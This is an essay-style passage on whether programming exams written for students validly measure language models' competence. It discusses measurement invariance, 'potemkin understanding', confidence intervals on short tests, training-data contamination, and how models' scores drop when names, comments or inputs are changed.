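A course pass bears most directly on the first definition, because an exam is a sample of tasks under stated conditions. But the success it shows is often far from reliable. In some courses a student can pass with 40% and so fail most of the tasks. Lister and colleagues imagine a course that uses their 12 questions as its exam and accepts that up to 25% of students will fail. Students with five right answers would move on to the next course, although the researchers doubt they would be ready for it.

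A pass is less direct evidence of an underlying ability, because one must first rule out other explanations, such as memorised answers or outside help. When a model passes, it is also an open question whether an exam designed for people measures the same ability in the model.

A pass is only partial evidence of the component skills, and how much it shows depends on what the course marks. McCracken and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions can't directly test whether students can create working programs, and GPT-4 passed PE1 and PE2 without writing one. At Tartu, the programming tests assess writing code and the exam requires tracing it, so good marks in both are evidence of a wider range of skills. Even then, a pass can hide a weakness if high marks in one part make up for low marks in another, as with ChatGPT's trouble with conceptual questions in the OCaml course.

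A pass is weak evidence that anyone has a theory in Naur's sense. Most programs in a first course are short, and students rarely need them again after the deadline. An autograder checks what a program does, not why its writer chose that design. When GPT-4 revised its projects in response to the autograder's comments, it was correcting faults against a fixed specification, which is easier than adapting a design to a new requirement. Teachers could test for a theory by returning each student's library program a month later, asking the student to add a record of past loans, and then spending ten minutes on questions about the changes. They could include such questions in the oral exams that many have introduced since ChatGPT appeared, but it is hard to ask students about their own programs in an ordinary written exam.

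## Whether an exam made for students measures the same thing in a model

When a student gets 80% on a Python exam, the teacher usually concludes more than the mark shows, for example that the student could write a similar program next week. Long experience with students supports that conclusion, but that experience may be a poor guide to what a language model can do after getting the same mark on the same exam.

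### What "validity" applies to

Testing specialists apply the words "valid" and "invalid" to the conclusions drawn from a test's scores rather than to the test itself. Their main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American bodies for education research, psychology and educational measurement have published it together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the *Standards*' definition of validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses.

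GPT-4's pass in PE1 is good evidence that the model could answer multiple-choice questions about basic Python. The pass is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could write a short program, since the course never requires one, and hardly any evidence that it could maintain a company's software.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, points out that scores depend on the test-takers and the setting as well as the questions. Researchers therefore have to find out whether a score means the same thing in different groups. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* gives the example of a student who saw the exam paper the night before. The student's answers may be perfect, but they don't show that the student knows the subject.

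Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure: first list the claims that an interpretation makes, then check the evidence for each. Applied to a model's exam result, Kane's approach gives four assumptions that have to hold before the marks support the competence claim:

1. The marks are right.
2. The items stand for a wider set of tasks, so that success on them would extend to others of the same kind.
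3. Success has the same meaning in a model as in the students for whom the teacher wrote the exam.
4. The ability carries over to programming outside the course.

The credit claim needs only the marks to be right, because a university gives credit for marks, whatever produced them.

Wrong marks can hide ability as well as exaggerate it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked models' answers and found that the evaluations were faulty and that scores on leading benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI) were close to the maximum. Autograders in programming courses often have too few tests. If no test uses an empty list, `average_positive` will get full marks even without the check on `count`. Teachers can fix this for both students and models by adding tests or reading the code.

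The assumption that passing means the same thing for a model as for a student is harder to check than the marks, because it concerns the test-taker as well as the test. The next section covers whether the exam questions represent a wider set of tasks, and the one after that covers programming outside the course.

### Early doubts about exam results

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it emphasised the model's results on exams for people, including a bar exam score in the 90th percentile. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that such exams aren't a valid way to compare people with models. One of their reasons was contamination, and they describe memorisation as a spectrum. Even a model that wasn't trained on the exact questions was almost certainly trained on similar ones, so it can answer the exam with shallower reasoning than a person needs.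 They add that professional exams overemphasise subject knowledge, which is what models are good at.

The point about similar questions is somewhat persuasive for a first programming course, because many textbooks and websites contain exercises on averaging a list. The point about subject knowledge is less persuasive, at least for exam questions that require a working program.

Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, identifies two assumptions that are reasonable for people but weren't yet for AI systems. One is that test-takers can't memorise vast amounts of text related to the questions. The other is that someone who answers correctly can apply the same idea in a new situation.

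Mitchell also describes systems that got the right answers by using unintended clues. One program classified skin tumours successfully, partly by checking whether the photograph contained a ruler, because images of harmless tumours tended not to include one. Another did well on a reasoning test in which answers containing certain words, such as "not", were more likely to be correct. A doctor could probably identify the same tumours without the ruler.

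Messick calls such an advantage "construct-irrelevant easiness". A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure, and scores rise when something unrelated to it makes an item easier. The opposite is construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when a poor reader fails a history test because the questions are long. Both can affect models. A familiar exercise may be so easy for a model that the result reveals little, and a question that relies on a picture may hide what a text-only model knows about the subject.

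### Equal ability and equal marks

Testing specialists have a precise way to state that an item works the same way in two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition of measurement invariance that the statistician William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the score on an item or a set of items, ξ (xi) is the ability behind the score, which we can't observe directly, and y is a particular level of that ability. The letter g stands for a group, such as language models. F gives the probability of each possible range of scores, and the vertical bar means "given that". The equation requires that once we know a test-taker's ability, whatever its level, knowing the group doesn't change the scores we should expect.

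An answer to the tracing item that uses `insert(0, n)` is either right or wrong, so invariance means that models and students with the same tracing ability have the same probability of getting it right. If 60% of students at a certain level of ability get it right, models at that level should also get it right 60% of the time. Models and students can still have different average scores, because one group may really be better at tracing.

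Sühr and colleagues also give a simple model of how ability produces the score on item i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ability, ξ, is zero. The loading λᵢ is the number of extra marks expected for each unit of ability, and εᵢ is the part of the score that ability doesn't explain, such as luck. Researchers can estimate the intercepts and loadings in each group and check whether they match.

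Suppose the item is to write `average_positive`, for 10 marks, and we set the average student's ability at zero. These numbers are invented:

| | Intercept α | Loading λ | Ability that goes with a mark of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6 | 2 | 1.5 units above average |
| Models | 9 | 0.2 | exactly average |

A student who scores 9 marks is probably a strong programmer, but a model with the same score could easily be a weak one. Even a model one unit below average would be expected to score 8.8, which might happen if the exercise is so common that nearly every model can reproduce it. Both answers would deserve a 9, but it would be a mistake to draw the same conclusion about ability from them.

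Researchers have no separate measure of ability, so they infer it from the pattern of scores across many items. They can detect an item on which models do unexpectedly well compared with the rest. But if something unrelated to ability makes every item easier for models by a similar amount, the statistics will look the same as if models were more able. A failed invariance test is therefore more informative than a successful one.

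### Evidence from a personality test

Sühr and colleagues' evidence comes from a personality questionnaire. One item, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks people how far they agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when the researchers gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

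This is a good reason not to use the questionnaire to describe GPT-4's personality, but it is weak evidence about programming exams. The 470 people differed from one another in open-mindedness, whereas the hundred sets of answers all came from the same model and differed mainly because of randomness in its output. If one person took a programming test a hundred times, we couldn't learn much from those scores about how good and bad programmers differ either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute.

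The alternative is to compare many models, but then researchers have to decide what counts as a representative sample. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which are versions of a few originals. In the programming course studies, Lepp and Kaimre tested five chatbots and Yan and colleagues tested ten models, which are too few for a serious test of invariance.

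Even with enough models, the common factor behind their scores may not be the ability researchers are looking for. Kearns (2025) analysed a large collection of benchmark results in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The usual statistical methods tended to extract a factor that stands in for model size, which has no equivalent in students. The scores may still reflect ability, since larger models may do better because they are more able. Kearns proposes a method that treats size as an influence on ability and ability as an influence on scores. It predicted results on new benchmarks better than an existing method that uses ability estimates from benchmark scores in place of size.

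Sühr and colleagues compare giving AI a test made for humans to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. The comparison suits personality tests better than programming exams. It is unclear what open-mindedness would be in a language model, but a program either returns 4.0 for `[3, -1, 5]` or doesn't, regardless of who or what wrote it.

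### Right answers without the concept

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes a different argument against transferring exams from people to models. Its premise is that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, so a good exam needs only enough questions to catch those misunderstandings.

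Among the numbers 0 to 3, the positions in the Python list `[4, 7, 1]` are 0, 1 and 2, because Python counts from 0. A beginner who counts from 1 will say 1, 2 and 3. If this is the only mistake beginners make, a teacher can detect it by asking whether 3 is a position, because a student who says no must have the right idea.

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. In their notation, an interpretation f marks every example of a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a minimal set of examples such that any person who classifies every example in S correctly must have f = f*. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend, if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S but f ≠ f*. A model that correctly rejected 3 but also rejected 1 would have potemkin understanding of list positions, because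 it would pass the teacher's test despite making a mistake that no beginner makes.

The researchers conclude that keystones are valid for models if models can misinterpret concepts in exactly the same ways as people. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because a keystone would also work if models made different mistakes, as long as each mistake led to a wrong answer on at least one question. The teacher could repair the test above by asking about 1 as well as 3. Designing such questions is harder for models, because teachers have had many years to learn what students get wrong, while models' mistakes are less familiar and can change with every new version.

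To measure how common the problem is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They treated a correct definition as the keystone and asked the models to use the concept. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write a rhyme that fitted it, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Among the concepts they had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating them and 0.40 for editing them. The rates for generating and editing are ordinary error rates. For classification, the researchers doubled the error rate so that random guessing, which gets half the questions wrong, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 means that the models got about 28% of the classifications wrong.

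In a second experiment, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and then graded its own answers, including some that it had made slightly wrong on purpose. About 31% of the grades were inconsistent with whether the model had meant the answer to be right, which gives a potemkin rate, again doubled, of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model approves a wrong answer that it believes is right. But they count every inconsistent grade as a misunderstanding, and some may have been slips that people make too.

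These results show convincingly that a correct definition was poor evidence that the models of 2024 and early 2025 could use a concept. They don't show that people are very different from the models, because no group of people did the same tasks. The researchers instead claim, with examples, that somebody who understands a concept wouldn't make such mistakes. Teachers of programming have good reason to doubt that a student who can define a concept understands it. McCracken and colleagues found that many first-year students knew about programming but couldn't write a calculator program. Mancoridis and colleagues recognise this problem and tried requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, but this improved the models' results on further questions only modestly.

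None of the 32 concepts comes from programming. *Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning* (2025) defines understanding a programming concept as being able to adjust later lines after a change in one place so that the program still does its job. For example, if `if count == 0` changes to `if count != 0` in `average_positive`, the model has to swap the two return statements. This definition would suit a similar experiment with programming concepts. The study describes existing models' understanding of such concepts as limited.

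*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models with public weights requests that no program could satisfy, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. The models invented something in 54% of their answers and refused in 31%. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be satisfied. One very large model made up code for every nonexistent package in two programming languages.

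Exams contain few impossible tasks, so a model could get full marks without anyone discovering this weakness. A student who can write working programs would normally find out that a package doesn't exist when trying to install it. But a coding agent could do the same, and the study recommends checking code against the packages that exist. Some of the difference between models and students may therefore come from the models' lack of tools.

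### What would show that success means the same thing

Researchers who build benchmarks have only recently begun to take these questions seriously. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Of these benchmarks, 38.2% used human exams or other existing material. Only 53.4% presented any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

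Bean and colleagues give an example of an exam that suits people but not models. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with large numbers. This omission matters less for people, because a person who solved the same problems could also multiply large numbers on paper, though slowly.

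*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three ways to justify a claim about ability. In the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal view, the ability must exist and differences in it must cause differences in scores. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl define an ability by its place in a "nomological network" of expected relations with other abilities and test results.

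Freiesleben prefers the network because it doesn't require researchers to find an ability inside the model, which is difficult for anything as broad as reasoning. For programming, the network would include the expectation that people who write good code can usually trace and explain code too. If models that are better at writing code are also better at tracing and explaining it, that is evidence that "programming ability" means something similar in models. If they aren't, either one of the tests is faulty or the ability has a different structure in models. Freiesleben admits there is no simple way to tell which, and would usually suspect the test first. The chatbots' uneven marks at Tartu are a reason to look into this, but they come from too few models to settle it.

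### Comparing models with students and predicting what models will do

Sühr and colleagues need measurement invariance to compare groups on an underlying trait. Without it, we can't say that a chatbot with 31 marks has more programming ability than a student with 27, even if both papers were marked correctly. But many people who test models want to know something else, such as whether a model will solve next year's exam. They can investigate that without any students, by checking how well models' scores on one exam have predicted their scores on the next.

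The critics largely accept this point. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions can be expected to score 95% on another sample from the same source. Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks can be useful for ranking models, but warn that the scores tend to be less stable than the rankings.

Messick makes a related distinction between measuring a trait and predicting performance. If a history test has long questions, a poor reader's score will understate their knowledge of history. But if the test is meant to predict performance in a job that requires both history and reading, the long questions are relevant. Similarly, familiarity with common exercises inflates a model's score as a measure of general programming ability, but it is a real advantage if the model's work will consist of such exercises.

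A pass doesn't have its usual meaning when a model earns it. Teachers let students with a passing grade move on to the next course because earlier students with that grade mostly coped. Experts may have set the pass mark by imagining a borderline student. None of this is evidence about models. To claim that a model with 70% is ready for the second course, we need to know how models with 70% in the first course have done in the second. We can get that evidence quickly by giving the model the second course, and then its result in the first hardly matters.

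### Is it unfair to demand a human method?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that exam results reveal very little about models, partly because models solve problems differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf's charge of anthropocentric bias applies to that reason, because a different method is a problem only if it fails where a person's method would succeed. Freiesleben similarly calls it "overly restrictive" to reserve talk of capabilities for humans, since such talk can help people describe and predict what models do.

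Sceptics want evidence that a model's score supports the conclusion drawn from it. No More Marking has some sympathy with the complaint that critics keep moving the goalposts, but points out that testing specialists have long demanded the same evidence for people. A teacher would also question full marks from a student who had practised on a dozen nearly identical papers.

A child who could multiply eight-digit numbers in a few seconds would probably be good at other mathematics, and a teacher might reasonably move that child to a more advanced class. That expectation depends on how skills go together in people. A pocket calculator multiplies even faster, but that is no reason to expect it to solve a word problem. It isn't biased to reject the expectation for a calculator, or to ask for separate evidence before accepting it for a language model.

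### Signs and samples

The calculator's answers are direct evidence that it can multiply, but not that it has wider mathematical talent. Psychologists who study hiring make a similar distinction. In 1968 Paul Wernimont and John Campbell contrasted tests that serve as signs of a tendency to behave in certain ways with samples of the behaviour itself. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), they believed that past performance best predicts future performance. They recommended checking an applicant's work history for examples of what the job requires and, if there were none, giving the applicant a work sample or simulation.

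Teachers care about multiple-choice answers mainly because students who choose correctly can usually do other programming tasks as well. That link depends on the test-taker, so a model's success on a quiz means what teachers take it to mean only if the same link holds in models.

A function that passes good tests is a sample of programming work. If the task was to average the positive numbers in a list, and the model's function does this and handles an empty list correctly, then the model has done a small piece of programming. Accepting this doesn't require a theory of the model's abilities, and the function is as useful as it would be if a student had written it. The objections from measurement invariance and potemkin understanding don't affect this modest conclusion.

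A model's familiarity with the exam questions matters when we draw conclusions about more than its ability to answer those questions. Messick insists that the principles of validity apply to work samples too, and mentions musicians who take a sight-reading test with a piece they already know. The test is a good sample of their playing, but it reveals little about how well they read unfamiliar music. Likewise, a model that writes a familiar function has shown that it can produce that function, and perhaps others like it.

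Teachers also choose exam questions with students in mind. They can leave out tasks that any student who passed would find easy, such as noticing that an instruction makes no sense, but those tasks may be difficult for a model. A set of code-writing questions can therefore be a fair sample of the programming that is hard for students and still miss what is hard for models. Adding questions based on models' known weaknesses would help, but adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

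Some items are both signs and samples. Tracing code by hand is part of debugging, so an answer that a test-taker works out and writes down is a sample of reading code. If the same question offers four options, a test-taker can get the right answer from clues in the wording or a lucky guess, without tracing the code. An oral question about why a program stores only the current borrower is a sample of explaining a design, which programmers regularly do for colleagues.

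The distinction makes some passes much better evidence of competence than others. GPT-4 passed PE1 and PE2 entirely on multiple-choice answers, so those passes support the competence claim only if quiz answers are as good a sign of competence in models as in students. At Tartu, Gemini's full marks on all six programs are better evidence that it can write Java than its high score on the exam's shorter questions.

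## Whether success carries over to new and altered questions

A model that passes a test has answered one set of questions, usually once. To conclude that it can program, or just that it would pass next year's test, we have to assume it would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. But it may have been lucky, it may have seen the questions before, or its success may depend on wording that another test wouldn't use.

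### How much 35 questions can show

GPT-4 answered 27 of 35 questions (77%) correctly on the PE1 summary test, where the pass mark was 70%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. The test score is then only an estimate of the score on the whole pool.

The usual way to express the uncertainty is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, but this works badly on short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval shrinks to nothing when a model gets everything right. GPT-4's 10 out of 10 on one PPP test would become "between 100% and 100%". They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for that test runs from 72% to 100%. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, gives the Wilson formula:

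limits = (p + z²/2n ± z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

Savelka and colleagues don't report a confidence interval for the summary test, but their counts are enough to calculate one. The score p is 27/35 = 0.7714, the number of questions n is 35, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

1. The first part of the numerator is 0.7714 + 0.0549 = 0.8263.
2. Under the square root, 0.17633 + 0.02744 = 0.20377. Dividing by 35, taking the root and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.1496.
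3. The denominator is 1 + 3.8416/35 = 1.1098.
4. The limits are (0.8263 − 0.1496)/1.1098 = 0.610 and (0.8263 + 0.1496)/1.1098 = 0.879.

The interval is therefore about 61% to 88%. If we drew many such tests and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score on the whole pool. This one includes the 70% pass mark, so the summary test alone doesn't show that GPT-4 would score above 70% on the pool. Even if its score on the pool were 77%, it would fail about one in six new tests of this length.

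GPT-4's score of 91 out of 107 across all five PE1 tests is much stronger evidence, with an interval of 77% to 91%. But these calculations assume that the questions are independent, and a model that misunderstands dictionaries may get several questions that use them wrong. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

### One answer per question

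Some of the uncertainty arises because the model can give different answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two-thirds of the variance in its score then comes from random variation in its answers, and one-third from the choice of questions. Asking each question twice and averaging the marks would cut the total variance by a third, and asking four times would halve it. Only adding more questions can reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

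Savelka and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question once and set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. A zero temperature makes a study easier to repeat but doesn't make the score a better estimate. A model that would answer a question correctly 55% of the time with randomness on gets full marks, while one that would do so 45% of the time gets nothing. In Miller's example, the total variance is the same as for a single run with randomness on. A student who uses a chatbot with different settings may also get a different score.

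Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same request in different ways. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. But different replies can earn the same mark. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the code in each experiment, and all of them were correct.

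Luck matters more when problems are near the limit of what a model can do. *When Elo Lies* (2026) had models attempt the same programming contests three times. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 on the first run, 1503 on the second and 1483 on the third, while Kimi K2's ratings stayed within 30 points of each other. A strong model should vary less on a beginners' exam, where few questions are difficult for it. Repeating the questions is still an easy precaution. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) asked each of its 200 questions five times.

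### Questions the model may have seen

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. First courses are especially prone to it because teachers everywhere set similar exercises, and many solutions are online. MBPP, a popular benchmark of beginner-level Python tasks, has been public for years, with solutions. *TRACER* (2026) also shows how a question can appear in training data in different words. One benchmark task is to write a function that checks whether every opening bracket has a closing one, and a dataset for the later stages of training contained the same task with a different description.

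Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a share a of the others right. Its expected score is:

score = c + (1 − c)a

A model that can answer 60% of new questions correctly will score 70% if it has memorised a quarter of the test's answers. That is enough to pass PE1, though the model would fail on new questions. For a model that can answer 95% of new questions correctly, the same amount of memorisation adds only about one point. Memorisation therefore distorts the scores of weak models much more than those of strong ones.

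One way to detect whether a model saw the questions in training is to compare its results on questions from before and after its training data ends. In a 2023 AI Snake Oil post, Narayanan and Kapoor described the best-known example. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent easy ones. If the two sets were equally hard for it, the chance of all ten successes falling in the older set would be about 1 in 185,000.

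The recent problems may have been harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor also tried easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. Difficulty is unlikely to have changed so much in a week. GPT-4 also produced a link to the right contest when they gave it the title of a problem, although it had no internet access.

Later studies found smaller drops. *ELABORATION* (2025) compared contest problems that models might have seen with newer ones.

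| Difficulty | Possibly seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77.5% | 71.8% |
| Middle | 47.7% | 31.5% |
| Hard | 16.9% | 7.7% |

The models' scores fell by more than half on hard problems but by only about 7% on easy ones. Easy contest problems are the closest to those in a first course, so the small drop suggests that contamination explains only a small part of these models' success at that level. The newer problems may also have been somewhat harder.

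*AlgoBench* (2026) includes altered versions of its problems, which help show whether the newer problems are harder. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. On the altered versions, its score fell only from 44.2% to 40.7% between the same years. The newer problems therefore seem to have been only slightly harder, and most of the drop on the originals probably comes from GPT-4o's familiarity with the older ones. But GPT-4o also did 23 points worse on the altered 2024 problems than on the 2024 originals, and memorisation can't be the main reason, because most of those originals appeared after its training data ended. The altered versions may have been harder, or GPT-4o may have been poor at adapting a known method.

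Researchers can also search the training data for the questions. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) searched two open collections of training text for solutions to MBPP and a similar benchmark. It found solutions to a significant portion of the tasks, and models did much better on tasks whose solutions resembled something in the data, regardless of the task's difficulty or length.

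The results of a search for exam questions in training data depend on what counts as a match. OpenAI checked GPT-4's exams by removing spaces and symbols, picking three random strings of 50 characters from each question and looking for exact copies in the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor call this method brittle because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed. For example, it could miss an exercise called `mean_above_zero` that has the same solution as `average_positive`.

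Newer models don't necessarily reproduce more memorized code. *ASAD* (2026), a study of automatic debugging, cites evidence that the Llama 3 and Mistral models treat an old public collection of bugs much like code they haven't seen. It also argues that models relying on memory would have fixed nearly all of the bugs, but the best result was 32.5%. The second argument is weak because a model can remember some fixes and not others.

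The safest approach is to use private or newly written questions, but these can end up in the training data of later models. Geng and colleagues chose assignments from autumn 2022 for their OCaml study because ChatGPT's training data ended before then. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* used homework from the same term to test GPT-4o. That model's training data runs to late 2023, so it could include any solutions that students had posted by then.

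Public benchmarks have the same problem. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, several well-known ones are now useful only for comparison with earlier work. One is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software. The best score on it had reached 97% by September 2026. The review also warns that questions can leak through AI-generated training data, or when developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model.

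### The code questions that GPT-4 missed

A new question may still look like an old one, so it also helps to know what a model relies on when it answers. For the 67 questions containing code that GPT-4 answered incorrectly, Savelka and colleagues read the model's explanations, sometimes changed the prompt and asked again, and sorted the errors by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Questions |
|---|---|
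| Several dependent steps of reasoning | 19 |
| Contradictory or changing answers | 14 |
| The question had another defensible reading | 13 |
| GPT-4 followed what the code seemed meant to do | 13 |
| GPT-4 was right at a higher temperature | 8 |

One of the ambiguous questions asked which line would load a file into a table. The official answer also stored the table in a variable, and GPT-4 chose an otherwise identical line that didn't, because the question hadn't asked for that. Savelka and colleagues say they might have given a student the mark for a similar explanation. Accepting all 13 defensible readings would raise GPT-4's score on questions with code from 81% to 85%. But that correction is one-sided, because the researchers didn't check GPT-4's correct answers for lucky guesses or bad reasoning.

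GPT-4 showed a different weakness on questions with several steps. One piece of code made two replacements in a sentence, and the second, which changed every ", me" to " different", seemed to undo the first. GPT-4 wrongly claimed that the code would restore the original sentence, although it explained the replacement command correctly when the researchers asked about it separately. In another question, GPT-4 had to choose which of four calls to a function had the right output. It could find the answer when it considered the function alone, but when given all four options, it accepted every one. Its score may therefore have depended on how the options were presented. The researchers didn't test whether reordering them would change its answers.

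In the 13 questions about apparent intent, GPT-4 seems to have based its answers on what a programmer probably meant instead of what the code did. One program calculated a result, but the last line, which printed it, was commented out (marked so that Python ignores the line). GPT-4 answered as if the line would run. Guessing the intent helps when a user makes a typo, but it gives the wrong answer in a tracing question.

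### Changing names and comments

If a model relies on apparent intent, misleading names and comments should lower its score even when the program works exactly as before. Here is the tracing item from the start of the course with both:

```python
total = [4, 7, 1]
sorted_list = []
for average in total:
    # add the number to the end of the list
    sorted_list.insert(0, average)
print(sorted_list)
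```

The answer is still `[1, 7, 4]`. A test-taker who trusts the name `sorted_list` might say `[1, 4, 7]`, and one who trusts the comment might say `[4, 7, 1]`.

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, made changes like these to 1,279 questions about what a program returns. Most of the 17 models they first tested date from 2024. Replacing names with generic ones like `Var_1` lowered the models' scores by 8.2 points on average when the programs came from real users of LeetCode, a practice site. The drop was only 2.4 points on artificial programs, where the function names were already uninformative. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which misleading names were often worse than random ones for searching code and spotting duplicates.

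Lam and colleagues then tested reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer. The table shows by how many percentage points each change lowered their scores on the 479 questions with LeetCode programs. "Structural changes" combines generic names, convoluted conditions and useless extra code.

| Change | 17 earlier models, average | o3-mini, high effort | DeepSeek-R1 |
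|---|---|---|---|
| Structural changes | 15.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Misleading comments | 16.0 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| Misleading printed messages | 15.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Wrong hint about the result | 17.8 | 28.4 | 0.6 |

The earlier models had to answer immediately in this comparison, which explains part of the difference. When GPT-4o worked step by step, its score on the unaltered questions rose from 69% to 92%, and the share of its score lost to misleading comments fell from 19% to 5%. Telling it to ignore the comments had almost no effect when it answered immediately.

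o3-mini did worse with more reasoning than with less only when it was given wrong hints. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, usually wasn't misled by them, but on four questions it produced over 32,000 tokens. On one of these, it worked out the right answer, then kept questioning it because of the hint and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times. Students might also doubt a correct answer if the exam paper contradicted it. Lam and colleagues didn't give the questions to students, so the results don't show that models are easier to mislead than students.

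### The models of 2025 and 2026

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested newer models on the artificial programs. They gave the programs new inputs, rewrote the code without changing its results (for example, by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop), or replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones.

| Model | Published questions | New inputs | Rewritten code | New names |
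|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 96% | 98% |

Gemini 3 Pro's results are good evidence that its success on short tracing questions doesn't depend on having seen them. It also answered correctly for every input on 97% of the programs, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2's results are harder to interpret. When Spiess and colleagues told it to pay attention to types and errors, its score on the published questions fell from 99% to 76%, although the questions hadn't changed. On new inputs, the same instructions lowered its score by less than 4 points. It did exceptionally well only on the published questions with the published instructions, as one would expect if it had memorised them in that form. But an unnoticed difference in how the model ran could produce the same pattern, and the much smaller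 GPT-5 Nano did better on every altered version, which is strange. These results are a good reason to distrust GPT-5.2's 99%, but they don't prove contamination.

Instructions also mattered when an input made the program crash. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the error 15% of the time with the original instructions, which don't mention errors, and 81% of the time with instructions that do. A teacher may therefore get a different result by asking what `average_positive` does with an empty list than by asking what it returns.

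Changing a question doesn't always make it harder. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) found that models sometimes predicted a program's output correctly only after the code had been changed. It also found that models sometimes gave faulty explanations for correct answers. The average score can therefore fall even when models improve on some questions, and a stable average doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

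Names matter more in some tasks than in others. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) asked models to work out the types of functions, a skill the OCaml course also tests. When the names were changed, the most robust of the top models were OpenAI's o3, which kept about 64% of its original accuracy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which kept about 62%.

Using a less common language is another way to make a task unfamiliar. In the newer OCaml study, the three best models fully mastered 70% to 74% of the homework, whereas top models exceed 90% on beginner-level Python benchmarks. The researchers caution that this isn't a direct comparison, because they also graded code quality and gave the models whole assignments at once.

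A cleaner experiment would keep the Python program and change one rule of the language. For example, the question could include a rule that `insert(0, n)` now adds `n` to the end of the list. The correct answer to the tracing item would then be `[4, 7, 1]`, and a model that still answered `[1, 7, 4]` would be following the usual rule instead of the one in the question.

### Is recognising patterns part of the course?

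Introductory courses teach a small set of patterns, such as keeping a running total, counting, finding the largest value and reversing a list. `average_positive` combines a filter, a total, a count and a check for division by zero. Teachers want students to recognise when to use these patterns, so it seems unfair to dismiss a model's answer for relying on a familiar one.

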